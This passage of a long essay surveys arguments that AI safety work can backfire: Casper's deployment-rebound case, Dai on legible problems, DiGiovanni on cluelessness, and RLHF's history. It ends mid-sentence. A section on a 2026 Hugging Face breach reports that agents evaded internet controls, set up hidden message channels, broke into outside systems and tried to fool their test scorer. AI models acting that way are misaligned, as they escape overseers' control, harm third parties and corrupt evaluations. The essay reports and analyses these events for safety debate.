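The entries are ranked by visibility rather than size, and most describe setbacks to a field rather than catastrophes. Whether some of them count as backfires also depends on whose decision is being assessed. For example, if a charismatic founder persuades donors to drop a better project, the founder's project has backfired, because the world is worse off than if the founder had done nothing. A donor choosing between the same two projects would treat the loss as an opportunity cost.

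One of the guide's historical examples is a case of failure rather than backfire. Ignaz Semmelweis found in 1847 that doctors saved lives by washing their hands, but he fell out with his colleagues, the hospital abandoned the practice, and thousands of patients died before later researchers proved him right. But without Semmelweis the doctors wouldn't have washed their hands either, so he made things worse only if his quarrels delayed the idea's acceptance.

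Max Dalton and Vollmer gave a more general reason for caution in the 2018 talk, which Kulveit cites. They said that when something is going unusually well, an arbitrary change is more likely to bring it closer to the average than to improve it. They thought effective altruism was doing unusually well for a social movement, and so had more to lose than to gain from unplanned side effects. Dalton said that a couple of days earlier he hadn't been able to see any such general reason.

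The name they gave this argument, "regression to the mean", isn't quite right, because a movement that owes its position partly to luck will tend to slip back whether or not anyone starts a project, so the project doesn't cause the slip. A better version of the argument is that a good position depends on many things being right at once, and an arbitrary change is more likely to make one of them worse than better. This covers only the unplanned part of a project's effect, and it depends on the field doing well. If AI safety is in a bad state, an arbitrary shock is more likely to improve things, and the same reasoning favours trying more projects.

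### The shortage of documented cases

A commenter called Halffull asked Kulveit for examples, adding that people give this kind of risk too much weight. Kulveit said he could probably name about ten projects or actions with large downsides, but that a list would cause controversy and not be much use. He gave hypothetical examples instead.

Vollmer did name one, Intentional Insights, a group whose clumsy marketing of effective altruism had alarmed the movement's established organisations. Halffull thought the movement had handled it well and suffered almost no damage. Vollmer disagreed, guessing that it had taken several weeks of senior staff time. If that is the best-known case, it is weak evidence that harms can match the greatest successes, because a few weeks of lost work is a far smaller harm.

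The 80,000 Hours guide gives a much larger example of harm. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and the following year a New York jury convicted its former chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had said he was earning to give, and the guide calls the affair a huge setback for the reputation of every area he was associated with. The case shows that one person can do great damage to causes he claims to support. But the damage came from fraud, so we can't infer much from it about the harm careful people might do through honest mistakes.

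Few cases would probably be documented even if harm were common. Vollmer, for one, prefers not to criticise well-intentioned projects in public. Harm can also fall on people whom nobody is studying. *Effective altruism's blind spot* (Koch and Klop, 2026) describes a cash-transfer programme in the Philippines. The World Bank's first evaluation found a 40% reduction in stunting among the children of families that received money, and presented the programme as a success. Other World Bank researchers later found that stunting had risen by 34% among the children of families that hadn't received any. The cash had pushed up food prices, including a 25% rise in the price of eggs, and stunting increased most in remote villages where many households were getting payments.

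Koch and Klop conclude that the harm almost completely offset the benefit, but that depends on how many children were in each group, which the two percentages don't show. Either way, the harm was at most about as large as the benefit, not orders of magnitude larger. The case is more useful as evidence that harm can go undetected. Child health is easy to measure compared with almost anything in AI safety, and the evaluators still missed the harm because they looked only at the people they were trying to help. The shortage of known backfires in AI safety is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, and even weaker evidence that they are common. The candidates for very large harm, such as RLHF and the founding of AI companies, remain disputed.

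### "Do not start projects"

The other main reply is that warnings about harm also do harm. By 2019, Kulveit thought people had simplified the argument into a slogan: don't start projects, because they fail and it's dangerous. He said the slogan was wrong and had kept the movement from doing some good work. It was partly a reaction to an earlier mood in which the advice was to start projects, found groups and "grow everything". He compared the changes to a pendulum, and thought many people were by then giving the risk too little weight again.

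The slogan does damage partly because of who listens to it. 80,000 Hours expects cautious people, who least need its warnings, to take them most seriously. Suppose ten careful founders each have an 80% chance of doing good and ten careless ones each have a 50% chance, for an average of 65%. If a general warning makes half of the careful founders give up but doesn't deter any of the careless ones, there are fewer projects and a larger share of them do harm, because the average chance of doing good falls to 60%.

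For choosing between particular projects, 80,000 Hours recommends dropping any option that might have a very bad result, then picking the most promising of the rest. It admits that the options with the greatest potential often have the biggest downsides too, so applying the rule strictly would exclude much of the most valuable work. In those cases it suggests getting training, matching outside scrutiny to the stakes and avoiding steps that are hard to reverse, such as growing too fast.

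It also tells founders to ask informed people in the field for their opinion. If others doubt that a project will achieve much, especially if they haven't looked at it closely, that is little reason to stop. But if a significant minority still expect serious harm after discussing the project, the founder should drop it.

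## The view that some mainstream safety work makes catastrophe more likely

Kulveit suspected that the most harmful projects are those in which a competent team achieves what it planned. Some people now think this describes much of ordinary technical safety research. They accept that the research may work, but worry that companies and governments will respond to its success in ways that leave the world in more danger.

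### More deployment, less risk each time

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI policy, took this position in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira. He would like to halt research on making superhuman systems pursue their creators' goals. That includes scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI whose work people can't easily check, and efforts to have AI systems do alignment research. Casper puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5% to 10%, and he supports a pause in development.

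His main argument borrows the Jevons paradox from economics. A more efficient steam engine burns less coal per mile, but it is also cheaper to run, so people run more engines and may burn more coal in total. Casper thinks safety research can work the same way. If companies can build very powerful systems at less risk, they will build and deploy more of them. In symbols,

total risk = amount of deployment × risk per deployment.

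If companies make 100 deployments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.1. If alignment research then halves the risk per deployment to 1 in 2,000, and companies respond by tripling their deployments to 300, the expected number rises by 50% to 0.15, even though each deployment is safer.

Total risk rises whenever deployment grows by a larger factor than risk per deployment falls. If research halves the risk per deployment, deployment has to more than double for total risk to rise. If research cuts it by 90%, deployment has to grow more than tenfold, so very effective research is harder to cancel out.

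The argument therefore depends on how strongly deployment responds to risk. Casper offers no estimate, though he finds it hard to see how the industry could be in any other situation. The best reply is that competition may push companies to release systems whatever the danger. Cheaper steam power led to more engines because the cost of coal had been limiting their use. If risk isn't limiting deployment in the same way, halving the risk from each system comes close to halving the total.

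Companies also bear only part of the risk. A chatbot that insults customers loses its maker sales, but most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall on other people. The rebound should therefore be largest for research that fixes everyday misbehaviour, as critics say RLHF did, increasing commercial demand. The rebound should be smallest for research on rare disasters that companies ignore when they decide what to release. Casper's target falls in between, because a superhuman system that ignored its owner's instructions would be both dangerous and hard to sell.

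Some of Casper's own evidence supports the reply. He cites three recent episodes: a version of ChatGPT flattered users to the point of sometimes coaching them in suicide, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and Grok later let people make fake nude pictures of others. Casper says these problems were foreseeable and that the industry had simple fixes for them by the end of 2023. He concludes that a lack of technical knowledge isn't the problem. But if companies release systems with faults they know how to prevent, fear of those faults can't be slowing them down much.

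### Who controls an aligned system

Casper has two other arguments that don't depend on deployment growing. One is that an aligned system does what its creators want, so alignment protects the world only from mistakes by well-meaning people. For every catastrophe that responsible people cause despite following best practice, he expects 10 or 100 from people who skip the precautions or want to do harm. The powerful agents that worry him most are the companies and countries that will control advanced AI. This is close to Schmied's worry about human takeover.

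How much this matters depends on where the risk comes from. If a fifth of it comes from systems escaping human control and the rest from misuse, research that halves the risk of escape lowers the total by a tenth. A one-eighth increase in the risk from misuse would cancel that gain. If the proportions were reversed, the risk from misuse would have to triple to cancel the gain from halving the risk of escape.

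Casper's favourite historical case is an example of safety work failing rather than backfiring, so it supports his argument less than it seems to. OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with filtered training data, blocks on certain requests and bans for people who broke the rules. Casper has looked for evidence that any online community regularly used it to make sexual deepfakes and found none. Stable Diffusion, a model of similar ability that anyone could download, came out four months later. Its training data included a lot of pornography. Sexual deepfakes are now easy to make. Casper concludes that safe systems don't make a safe world. That is a fair conclusion, but nothing in the case suggests that DALL-E 2's safeguards made deepfakes more common.

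He also argues that companies have a strong incentive to use alignment research for safety-washing. The research lets them build what they already wanted to build and advertise the safety benefits, without asking whether they should introduce the technology or how much power it gives them. He says that if he secretly wanted his company to deploy more recklessly, he would try to sell this research to the public. The temptation is greater when a safety benchmark mostly tracks capability, because more capable models then look safer.

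Safety-washing can increase total risk without passing the threshold in the Jevons calculation. If publicity increases deployment by 20% without changing the risk per deployment, total risk rises by 20%. This is a reason to object to exaggerated claims, but research that lowers the risk can still do good even if a company exaggerates its benefits.

Casper still does technical work on removing dangerous abilities from models and on building safeguards that people can't easily strip out of openly released ones. He exempts this work from his criticism because it makes systems less capable in certain areas. That exemption may not hold, since a company might be more willing to release a model that can't help anyone build a weapon. His policy proposals avoid this problem by acting on deployment directly. He favours taxes, legal liability for harm and almost any measure that slows development.

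### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, distinguishes AI safety problems by whether they are likely to delay companies' deployment of advanced AI. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, Dai (2025) calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment until someone solves it. He calls a problem "illegible" if it is so obscure, or so easy to overlook, that they may allow deployment anyway.

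Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment, so deployment comes sooner and leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders don't know about. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, for the same reason that work on capabilities does. He reached this view while trying to understand why he felt bad about Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in the field.

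Dai's follow-up list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, gives examples. AI systems may coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated. They may also need to be good at philosophy before people can trust them to help with safety research or to avoid catastrophic philosophical errors later. In the Forethought interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether the leading systems' wisdom will lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

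An example with invented numbers shows what his argument requires. Suppose that deploying AI with a visible problem unsolved carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that hidden problems carry a separate risk, which falls by two percentage points for each extra year people can work on them. A project then solves the visible problem a year early. If leaders would have waited for the solution, deployment happens a year sooner and the project has added two points of risk. If they would have deployed anyway, the project has removed ten points. The project therefore increases risk on average only if the chance that leaders would have waited is above 83%.

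Dai's argument depends on that chance and on how quickly extra time reduces the hidden risk. Competitors may push a company to release a system even when its leaders can see a 20% chance of disaster, and an unsolved visible problem can kill people just as a hidden one can. However, requiring government approval makes waiting more likely. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a US Senate bill that would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and they say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Dai's argument becomes stronger the more firmly officials refuse to approve models with known problems, unless they also learn to ask about less obvious ones.

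Dai anticipates another objection, which he attributes to Christiano, that some hidden problems can't be solved until visible ones are. For instance, aligning today's models may teach researchers what they need to know to align systems that people can no longer supervise. Dai answers that this depends on how promising the methods for aligning those later systems are, and that there may be still more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

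One commenter was suspicious of any argument against an improvement on the grounds that other people might respond badly to it. The standard reply, the commenter wrote, is "good things are good". The answer in the thread was that this reply would also excuse capabilities research, because a more capable AI also does harm only if people respond badly, by deploying it too soon or failing to secure it. The comparison shows that indirect effects count, but not that they usually outweigh the direct benefit.

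Dai most wants people to make hidden problems visible. He considers this almost as good as solving them, since leaders would then hold back until someone does. He also notes that work on an obscure problem may start out beneficial but become harmful once it has made that problem obvious, if others remain hidden. He therefore thinks organisations should be ready to change direction. His preferred work has less risk of backfire but a considerable risk of failure. After writing out his list, he found it hard not to feel somewhat hopeless about getting the relevant people to understand everything on it.

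### Warnings that never arrive

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first argues that safety work can fail to make a difference. On its account, AI companies pay for safety work until another dollar spent on it earns them no more than a dollar spent on capabilities, so an outsider changes almost nothing by doing work the companies would soon have paid for anyway.

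The post then compares society's concern about AI to a thermostat. Visible incidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety. As incidents become rarer, people relax and the effort declines. Donors who pay to prevent incidents may simply be replacing effort that the incidents would have prompted.

This becomes an argument about backfire if AI could eventually become able to take over the world. After that point, inadequate safety would lead to a takeover rather than a warning, so the best hope may be that large warning incidents beforehand lead to a treaty. Safety work that prevents those incidents could then be "a bit harmful". The harm would be small because the incidents might not have helped much anyway. Small early incidents could have prompted the same safety work, which would have prevented the large ones.

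One example is AI control, the use of monitoring and restrictions to limit what an untrustworthy system can do. The author would ideally leave these measures off while AI is too weak to take over even without them, so that problems become visible, and have them on by the time they are all that prevents a takeover. But nobody knows exactly when that will be, and the author is unsure how long it would take to put the measures in place.

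### The Hugging Face incident

The post's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the post, OpenAI's safety effort had fallen behind its models' abilities, and the break-in was a large warning that made companies and governments much more aware of the risk.

First-hand reports confirm that the warning was large. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills in July 2026 when the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI, carried out over six days by three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety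 organisations.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the three, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of them worked together on the attack, and most of those were trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer of their test.

The reports fit less well with the idea that OpenAI simply put too little effort into safety. The warning came from a safety test in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do and what protection they would need before release.

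Smaller warnings also preceded the breach. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the team's discovery was. Their repairs happened to delete the agents' message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs. There was little corrective response until the agents had broken into another company.

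Even a large incident has to be investigated before its cause is clear. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Safety researchers were needed to establish what the models had been trying to do. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such cases and let outsiders lead or review investigations of the worst. That would provide more warning from each incident without requiring more incidents.

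The aftermath also bears on Dai's argument. OpenAI locked away the model most responsible and delayed its main training runs, so leaders do sometimes wait when they can see a problem. But a primary cause was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by unintended means. OpenAI illustrates it with an example from about a decade earlier, so leaders had been able to see the problem for years, but they stopped for it only after it had led to an attack on somebody else.

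### Did the warning work?

If incidents prompt no useful regulation, preventing them has no downside. Washington responded quickly at first to the OpenAI hack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and by 23 July members of the House of Representatives had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A second House bill, on security standards for AI agents, followed in September. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) presents it as a response to the breach. Senators from both parties also demanded information from OpenAI.

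The Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). At a hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators there disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A Republican objection also blocked Senator Mark Warner's safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

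By early December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills, none of them yet law, that would give the government power to block dangerous models. The White House had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

So a response followed the incident, but it's hard to tell how much of it the incident caused. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people close to the Senate talks said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation.

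Whether preventing an incident does harm depends on how likely the incident is to lead to rules that work and how likely it is to get out of hand. Suppose good rules would lower the later risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and an incident has a 5% chance of bringing them about. Letting the incident happen then lowers the later risk by an average of half a point. If one such incident in 100 would itself become a catastrophe, letting it happen also adds a full point of risk, even before counting the ordinary damage. With the other figures unchanged, preventing the incident does harm only if the chance of good rules is above 10%.

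The post's example of a welcome warning is an AI that copies itself out of its company and hacks data centres and cryptocurrencies before people contain it. The chance of losing control in such a case can't be negligible. Cotra expects future groups of agents to be able to hide their tracks better, and isn't sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late. If she is right, holding back control measures in the hope of more warnings could leave people with neither the measures nor the warnings.

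The post still recommends much safety work. Its author favours ambitious alignment research that does little to prevent today's incidents, and control research that stays secret until companies need it. The author also wants people who care about existential risk to keep working inside AI companies, partly so that the companies don't cover up problems in ways that produce deceptive systems. Above all, the post recommends funding political advocacy and ways to verify a treaty, so that somebody has a plan ready when the next large incident comes. The author accepts that technology companies might respond by spending more on lobbying, which would be another thermostat, but thinks they would have to spend much more than the advocates because the public doesn't trust the companies.

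## The view that nobody can tell whether the effect is good or bad

Casper and Dai think they can tell which kinds of safety work are likely to do harm. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, and DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubt that anyone can, at least when the assessment includes effects on the very distant future. Karnofsky concludes that the work is barely more likely to help than to hurt but is still worth doing, while DiGiovanni thinks nobody has grounds to claim even that small advantage.

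### Karnofsky and Wiblin on the odds

In the 2025 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, host Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone working on a well-defined safety project could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were closer to 51/49, a figure that had come up often ten years earlier. Karnofsky said the odds are worse than 51/49. He expects them to approach "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny positive amount, as people discover more of what they should have taken into account.

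His main example is alignment research. Besides the more familiar worries about false security and human takeover, he suggests that AIs might have run things better than people, in which case alignment would keep "intellectually unsophisticated" humans in charge of the universe forever. The research also carries ordinary dangers, such as a good safety researcher annoying the wrong person at the wrong time.

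Wiblin was more optimistic. He thought there was about a 60% chance that people looking back in 20, 30 or 50 years would think work on interpretability, alignment or security had been for the best. But he also thought that by far the most likely result was that the work would make no difference, so his 60% must be s, the chance that the work helps if it has any effect. (He had first counted neutral results in the other 40%, which can't be right if nearly all the work turns out neutral.) If q, the chance of any effect, is 5%, this gives a 3% chance of helping, a 2% chance of harm and a 95% chance of no effect.

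The two men's views are closer than their numbers. Karnofsky said he would probably accept 60/40 for a narrower goal, but that most people who go into AI safety hope to improve the next several billion years. Wiblin compared the path between an action and its eventual effects to a pinball machine. Suppose a project has 60/40 odds of having helped after 50 years, and history then passes through four turning points, each with a 20% chance of reversing the project's effect. The final odds are about 51/49.

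Caring about more outcomes also makes it harder to tell whether work does good or harm. Someone who wants only to prevent an AI takeover has one outcome to check, but Karnofsky, like Schmied, worries that preventing an AI takeover can make a human takeover more likely. He sees the same problem in most work that involves policy, including attempts to keep a government's options open.

Most of this doubt isn't specific to AI. Karnofsky thinks that giving out bed nets to prevent malaria would also have nearly 50/50 odds of doing more good than harm if people judged it by its effects on all future generations. But people disagree more about the goal in AI. Almost everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI some group is usually trying to achieve the opposite of a project's goal.

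Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important cause to work on, because so much depends on it, but he doesn't rank it many times above the alternatives because he is unsure whether the work will do good or harm. If the possible gains and harms are equal in size, the expected value is qG(2s − 1), so a project with a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing harm is worth 0.2qG over 50 years. If the long-run stakes are 1,000 times as large, a 50.01% chance of doing good gives the same expected value, and a 50.1% chance gives ten times as much.

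A tiny advantage is therefore enough if the stakes are high, but it has to be real. In the pinball example, the odds never fall below 50% because each turning point is more likely to preserve the project's effect than to reverse it. If the chance of reversal were 60%, a single turning point would change 60/40 odds to 48/52. Karnofsky is somewhat reassured because he thinks doubling the whole field would probably have better odds than 51/49. That holds if the average project is slightly more likely to help than to hurt, which DiGiovanni disputes.

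### From complex cluelessness to unawareness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of being clueless about an action's long-run effects. In simple cases, there is no particular reason to expect the unforeseen effects to be good rather than bad. Someone who saves a drowning child may have saved a future dictator, but may just as easily have saved the person who would have stopped one. In complex cases, there are reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better, there are also reasons to think that the other option's would, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Safety research looks like a complex case. It may make AI companies more careful, but it may also make them more confident, and there are specific reasons to expect each effect.

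DiGiovanni thinks much of this cluelessness comes from what he calls unawareness. People have imagined some outcomes only in outline. For example, "AIs take over" covers both worlds run by spiteful AIs and worlds run by kind ones, which could differ enormously in value. Other outcomes haven't occurred to anyone.

In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) gives a three-premise argument about impartial altruists, who want to do what is best for everyone, however distant in space or time.

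His normative premise is that, to prefer project A to project B, such people need grounds for expecting that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems sensible or follows a good rule of thumb.

The conceptual premise is that someone with a vague enough picture of the consequences has no grounds for saying that A's expected value is higher than B's, lower, or the same. Choosing a precise number anyway would be arbitrary, and so would always insisting on an informal best guess.

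The empirical premise is that everybody's picture really is that vague, for any two actions.

If all three are true, impartial altruism gives no reason to choose any action over any other. Doing nothing counts as one of those actions, so this isn't an argument for caution. One reader asked DiGiovanni whether it applied even to a choice between torturing his family and giving $100 to an animal charity. DiGiovanni said it did if only total welfare is considered, but that conscience and other moral norms still rule out the torture. He thinks some things still matter, because people can be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on adding up every consequence.

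The empirical premise is the most surprising, and DiGiovanni offers several reasons for it. Superintelligence and space colonisation would work in ways that nobody has experienced. People may be more likely to think of possibilities they find interesting, in which case the ones they know about aren't a fair sample. People trying to do good on a large scale have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their opinion of a project.

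DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with AI control, using figures that he calls wild guesses. In one version, the work makes it 2 percentage points less likely that rogue AIs permanently take over and colonise space, a future worth 0.7. Of those 2 points, 1 goes to a future run by benevolent humans, 0.1 to one run by malevolent humans (worth −0.2) and 0.9 to other futures worth nothing on balance. The project's value is +0.0058 if the benevolent humans' future is worth 2, but −0.0122 if that future is worth only 0.2. DiGiovanni considers both 2 and 0.2 plausible. The project has positive value only if the benevolent humans' future is worth more than 1.42.

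The result depends heavily on the 0.7. If the rogue AIs' future had a value of zero instead, the project would be worth doing in both cases. A reader who is confident that such a future would be worthless can therefore answer this version of the argument, but DiGiovanni has others in which the control work itself backfires by making an AI takeover more likely.

### What a range of probabilities does to a decision

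If someone can only narrow a project's chance of helping, s, to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the harm would be as large as the gain, the project's expected value is between −0.2qG and +0.2qG.

Someone who treats every value in the range as equally likely gets an average of zero, and is indifferent between the project and doing nothing. With any bonus, however small, they would choose the project. If the project was also certain to do 0.01qG of good in some other way, DiGiovanni would still suspend judgment, because the range would run from −0.19qG to +0.21qG. On his rule, one option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability in the range, so the bonus would have to be more than 0.2qG for the project to be better than doing nothing.

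A high failure risk doesn't resolve the problem. If q falls from 50% to 1%, the range narrows from ±0.1G to ±0.002G but is still centered on zero.

The indecision can be resolved if the possible harm is smaller. If the harm would be half as large as the gain, the same range for s gives an expected value between +0.1qG and +0.4qG, so the project is worth doing at every probability in the range. Imprecise credences prevent a decision only when the range includes the break-even point, which is one third in this case.

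### How wide should the range be?

Greaves and William MacAskill deny that any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine the case for trying to improve the far future. They think no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they considerably underestimate how easily such efforts could backfire. Neither side bases its lower limit for lives saved on data, so history is one of the few places to look for evidence.

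In a question session with DiGiovanni in July 2026, a participant called Ben asked for the clearest known reversal, a case where people were confident that something was good, then learned of a new consideration and became confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to eat less beef. Many people who cared about animals probably thought these were clearly good until they realised that people might replace beef with meat from smaller animals, and many more animals would suffer. He also thought Ben's standard was too strict, because even a shift from a very uncertain "good on balance" to a very uncertain "bad on balance" suggests that the first verdict wasn't reliable.

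Ben wasn't persuaded. He remembered reading about the small-animal problem in a 2007 post. DiGiovanni's main AI example is that early warnings about the technology may have encouraged people to build it, but Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and by 2015 someone had told Ben that an AI safety organisation was doing net harm for this reason. Ben said that in both cases people had misjudged a risk they knew about. He also thought the search for considerations that would overturn everyone's priorities had produced mostly refinements since 2016.

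DiGiovanni replied that many of these people had known of the risk only vaguely, without seeing the specific ways it could come about. This makes his historical claim easier to support but less alarming. If knowing of a risk only vaguely counts as unawareness, so do many ordinary estimation errors, which people can often correct by estimating more carefully.

Another participant thought effective altruism was too young to provide a test, and suggested looking back 1,000 years. Alchemists looking for eternal life developed gunpowder, and couldn't have imagined modern warfare. This is a better example of something nobody foresaw. But somebody else would probably have invented gunpowder eventually, so the harm the alchemists did is only what came from having it sooner.

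### Why not act on a best guess?

The most common reply is that people should average over the range and act on the result. Carl Shulman, one of the critics DiGiovanni answers, finds a range of exactly 0.4 to 0.6 suspiciously convenient, because no other range of that width averages 50%. Moving the range up by one percentage point would make the average expected value +0.02qG. Shulman also cites evidence that coarser probabilities make forecasts about international politics less accurate.

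DiGiovanni answers that averaging requires weights, and choosing them is as arbitrary as choosing a single probability. He thinks success in forecasting world politics is impressive but is little evidence of an ability to predict how superintelligence would affect the universe. The forecasting record seems more relevant to Wiblin's question about the next few decades than to Karnofsky's question about the next several billion years.

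MacAskill argues that an action's butterfly effects cancel out on average. DiGiovanni doesn't think people can assume the same of all the effects they are unaware of. Discovering a new way for a project to backfire is also evidence about what remains undiscovered, so there is no reason to expect an exact balance. Robi Rahman replied in a comment that this was great news, because people could correct their estimates in the direction of the evidence. DiGiovanni said the evidence points in several directions, and that the overall correction is unclear.

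Michael Dickens objects that the same argument would rule out everyday decisions such as eating a sandwich, since nobody can list every way it might kill them. He sees forecasting as a spectrum from dice to geopolitics to the far future, with no obvious point at which best guesses stop being useful. He adds that mathematicians can often tell that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so people can have good reasons for a belief that they can't yet explain.

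DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree, but he thinks the important question is whether arbitrary choices about the missing details would change the answer. For sandwiches they wouldn't, because people understand how sandwiches work and have eaten a great many safely. The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks. We know mathematicians' hunches are worth trusting because mathematicians eventually find out whether many of them were right, and nobody has had that kind of feedback about the far future.

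A competition for critiques of the argument attracted 76 essays, and Aldred and Tremlett announced the winners in *Results* in August 2026. Elliott Thornley won first prize for arguing that even someone with imprecise credences can sometimes rule an option out. Suppose project A's expected value rises steadily from −1 to +1 across the range of probabilities, project B's falls steadily from +1 to −1, and project C's is −0.1 throughout. Neither A nor B is better than C at every probability, but tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of zero at every probability, so C can be ruled out.

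This is a problem for the claim that no option is ever better than another, but it doesn't settle whether to choose A or B. Thornley suggests choosing an option that is the single best one on at least one probability in the range. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, thought this was very weak support for a choice. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one set of probabilities but terrible on another, in which case the person should leave and campaign for a pause.

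Magnus Vinding proposed replacing DiGiovanni's yes-or-no rule with degrees of justification. One of his measures takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges of expected value and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. A project with a range of −0.1 to +0.3 scores 0.5 against doing nothing, while one with a range of −0.2 to +0.2 scores 0. DiGiovanni's rule treats the two projects alike. Vinding's approach seems to be an improvement if people can say roughly where their ranges begin and end. Clifton doubts that they can, and DiGiovanni thinks the degrees would be too vague to help.

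The other second-prize essay defended a form of "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects that people are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In this version, an option is better if it is better for some particular person and worse for nobody, leaving out people for whom nobody can tell which option is better. DiGiovanni found the essay well argued but doubts the rule would settle many real choices. A donation to prevent malaria would seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and nobody knows how these effects balance out.

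The judges said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds, and they didn't award a larger prize of up to $50,000. Their verdict isn't strong evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, and Clifton and Andreas Mogensen had both done similar work before.

DiGiovanni points out that people who reject his argument should still work out where it fails, because the answer affects what they should do. If people can reasonably set aside effects that nobody can assess, that arguably favours causes with near-term benefits. If they should make a best guess about all the consequences, they have to include the strange possibilities on Karnofsky's list and look for projects that still seem good.

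### Why more research may not settle it

Research reduces ordinary uncertainty. An estimate of a possibly biased coin's chance of landing heads is usually accurate to within about ten percentage points after 100 tosses, and to within about one after 10,000. If a project's possible gain and harm were equal, and a funder could narrow the estimated chance that it helps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.52–0.58 in this way, the project would be worth doing at every probability in the new range.

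But this depends on seeing how the coin lands, and no funder will be around to see a project's effects over billions of years. Researchers can test their predictions over shorter periods, but DiGiovanni sees no reason to expect accuracy over a few years to extend to the long term with the precision needed. Research can also widen the range, since finding one consideration that reverses the answer is a reason to suspect there are more.

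Choosing to do research also has unknown long-run effects. A person who spends a year studying which projects are safe might end up with a worse plan than they would have followed otherwise. In DiGiovanni's view, the benefits of the research are speculative too, and nobody can say whether they outweigh the possible harm.

*The Learning Trap*, another competition entry, uses computer simulations to compare an agent that acts on precise best guesses with one that has imprecise credences. DiGiovanni takes one of its models to show that agents do better by exploring unfamiliar options and then using what they have learned than by sticking to what they know. He grants this if they have enough time. But people don't know how much time they have, and exploring could do harm before they learn enough to benefit.

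He doesn't think people have to stay clueless forever. In the July session, he said the problem is mostly the lack of a good enough theory, though such a theory would have to account for a "ludicrously complex" set of factors. He thought sufficiently advanced AI might overcome this, unless some of the necessary information is impossible for anyone to get. He also guessed that people are already slightly better at predicting long-term outcomes than they were centuries ago, mainly because living through rapid progress in AI makes it easier to reason about what will shape the far future.

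## Did research on human feedback speed up AI?

In 2023, Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued about how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of RLHF. Their estimates range from a few days to a couple of months. Both tried to estimate the same harm in the same units, whereas most of the numbers in the arguments so far are invented to illustrate a point.

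### From backflips to chatbots

RLHF is for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A simple formula for success will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted, and the paper connects this problem to concerns about misalignment. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, and *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) presents it as technical safety research.

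The method repeats three steps:

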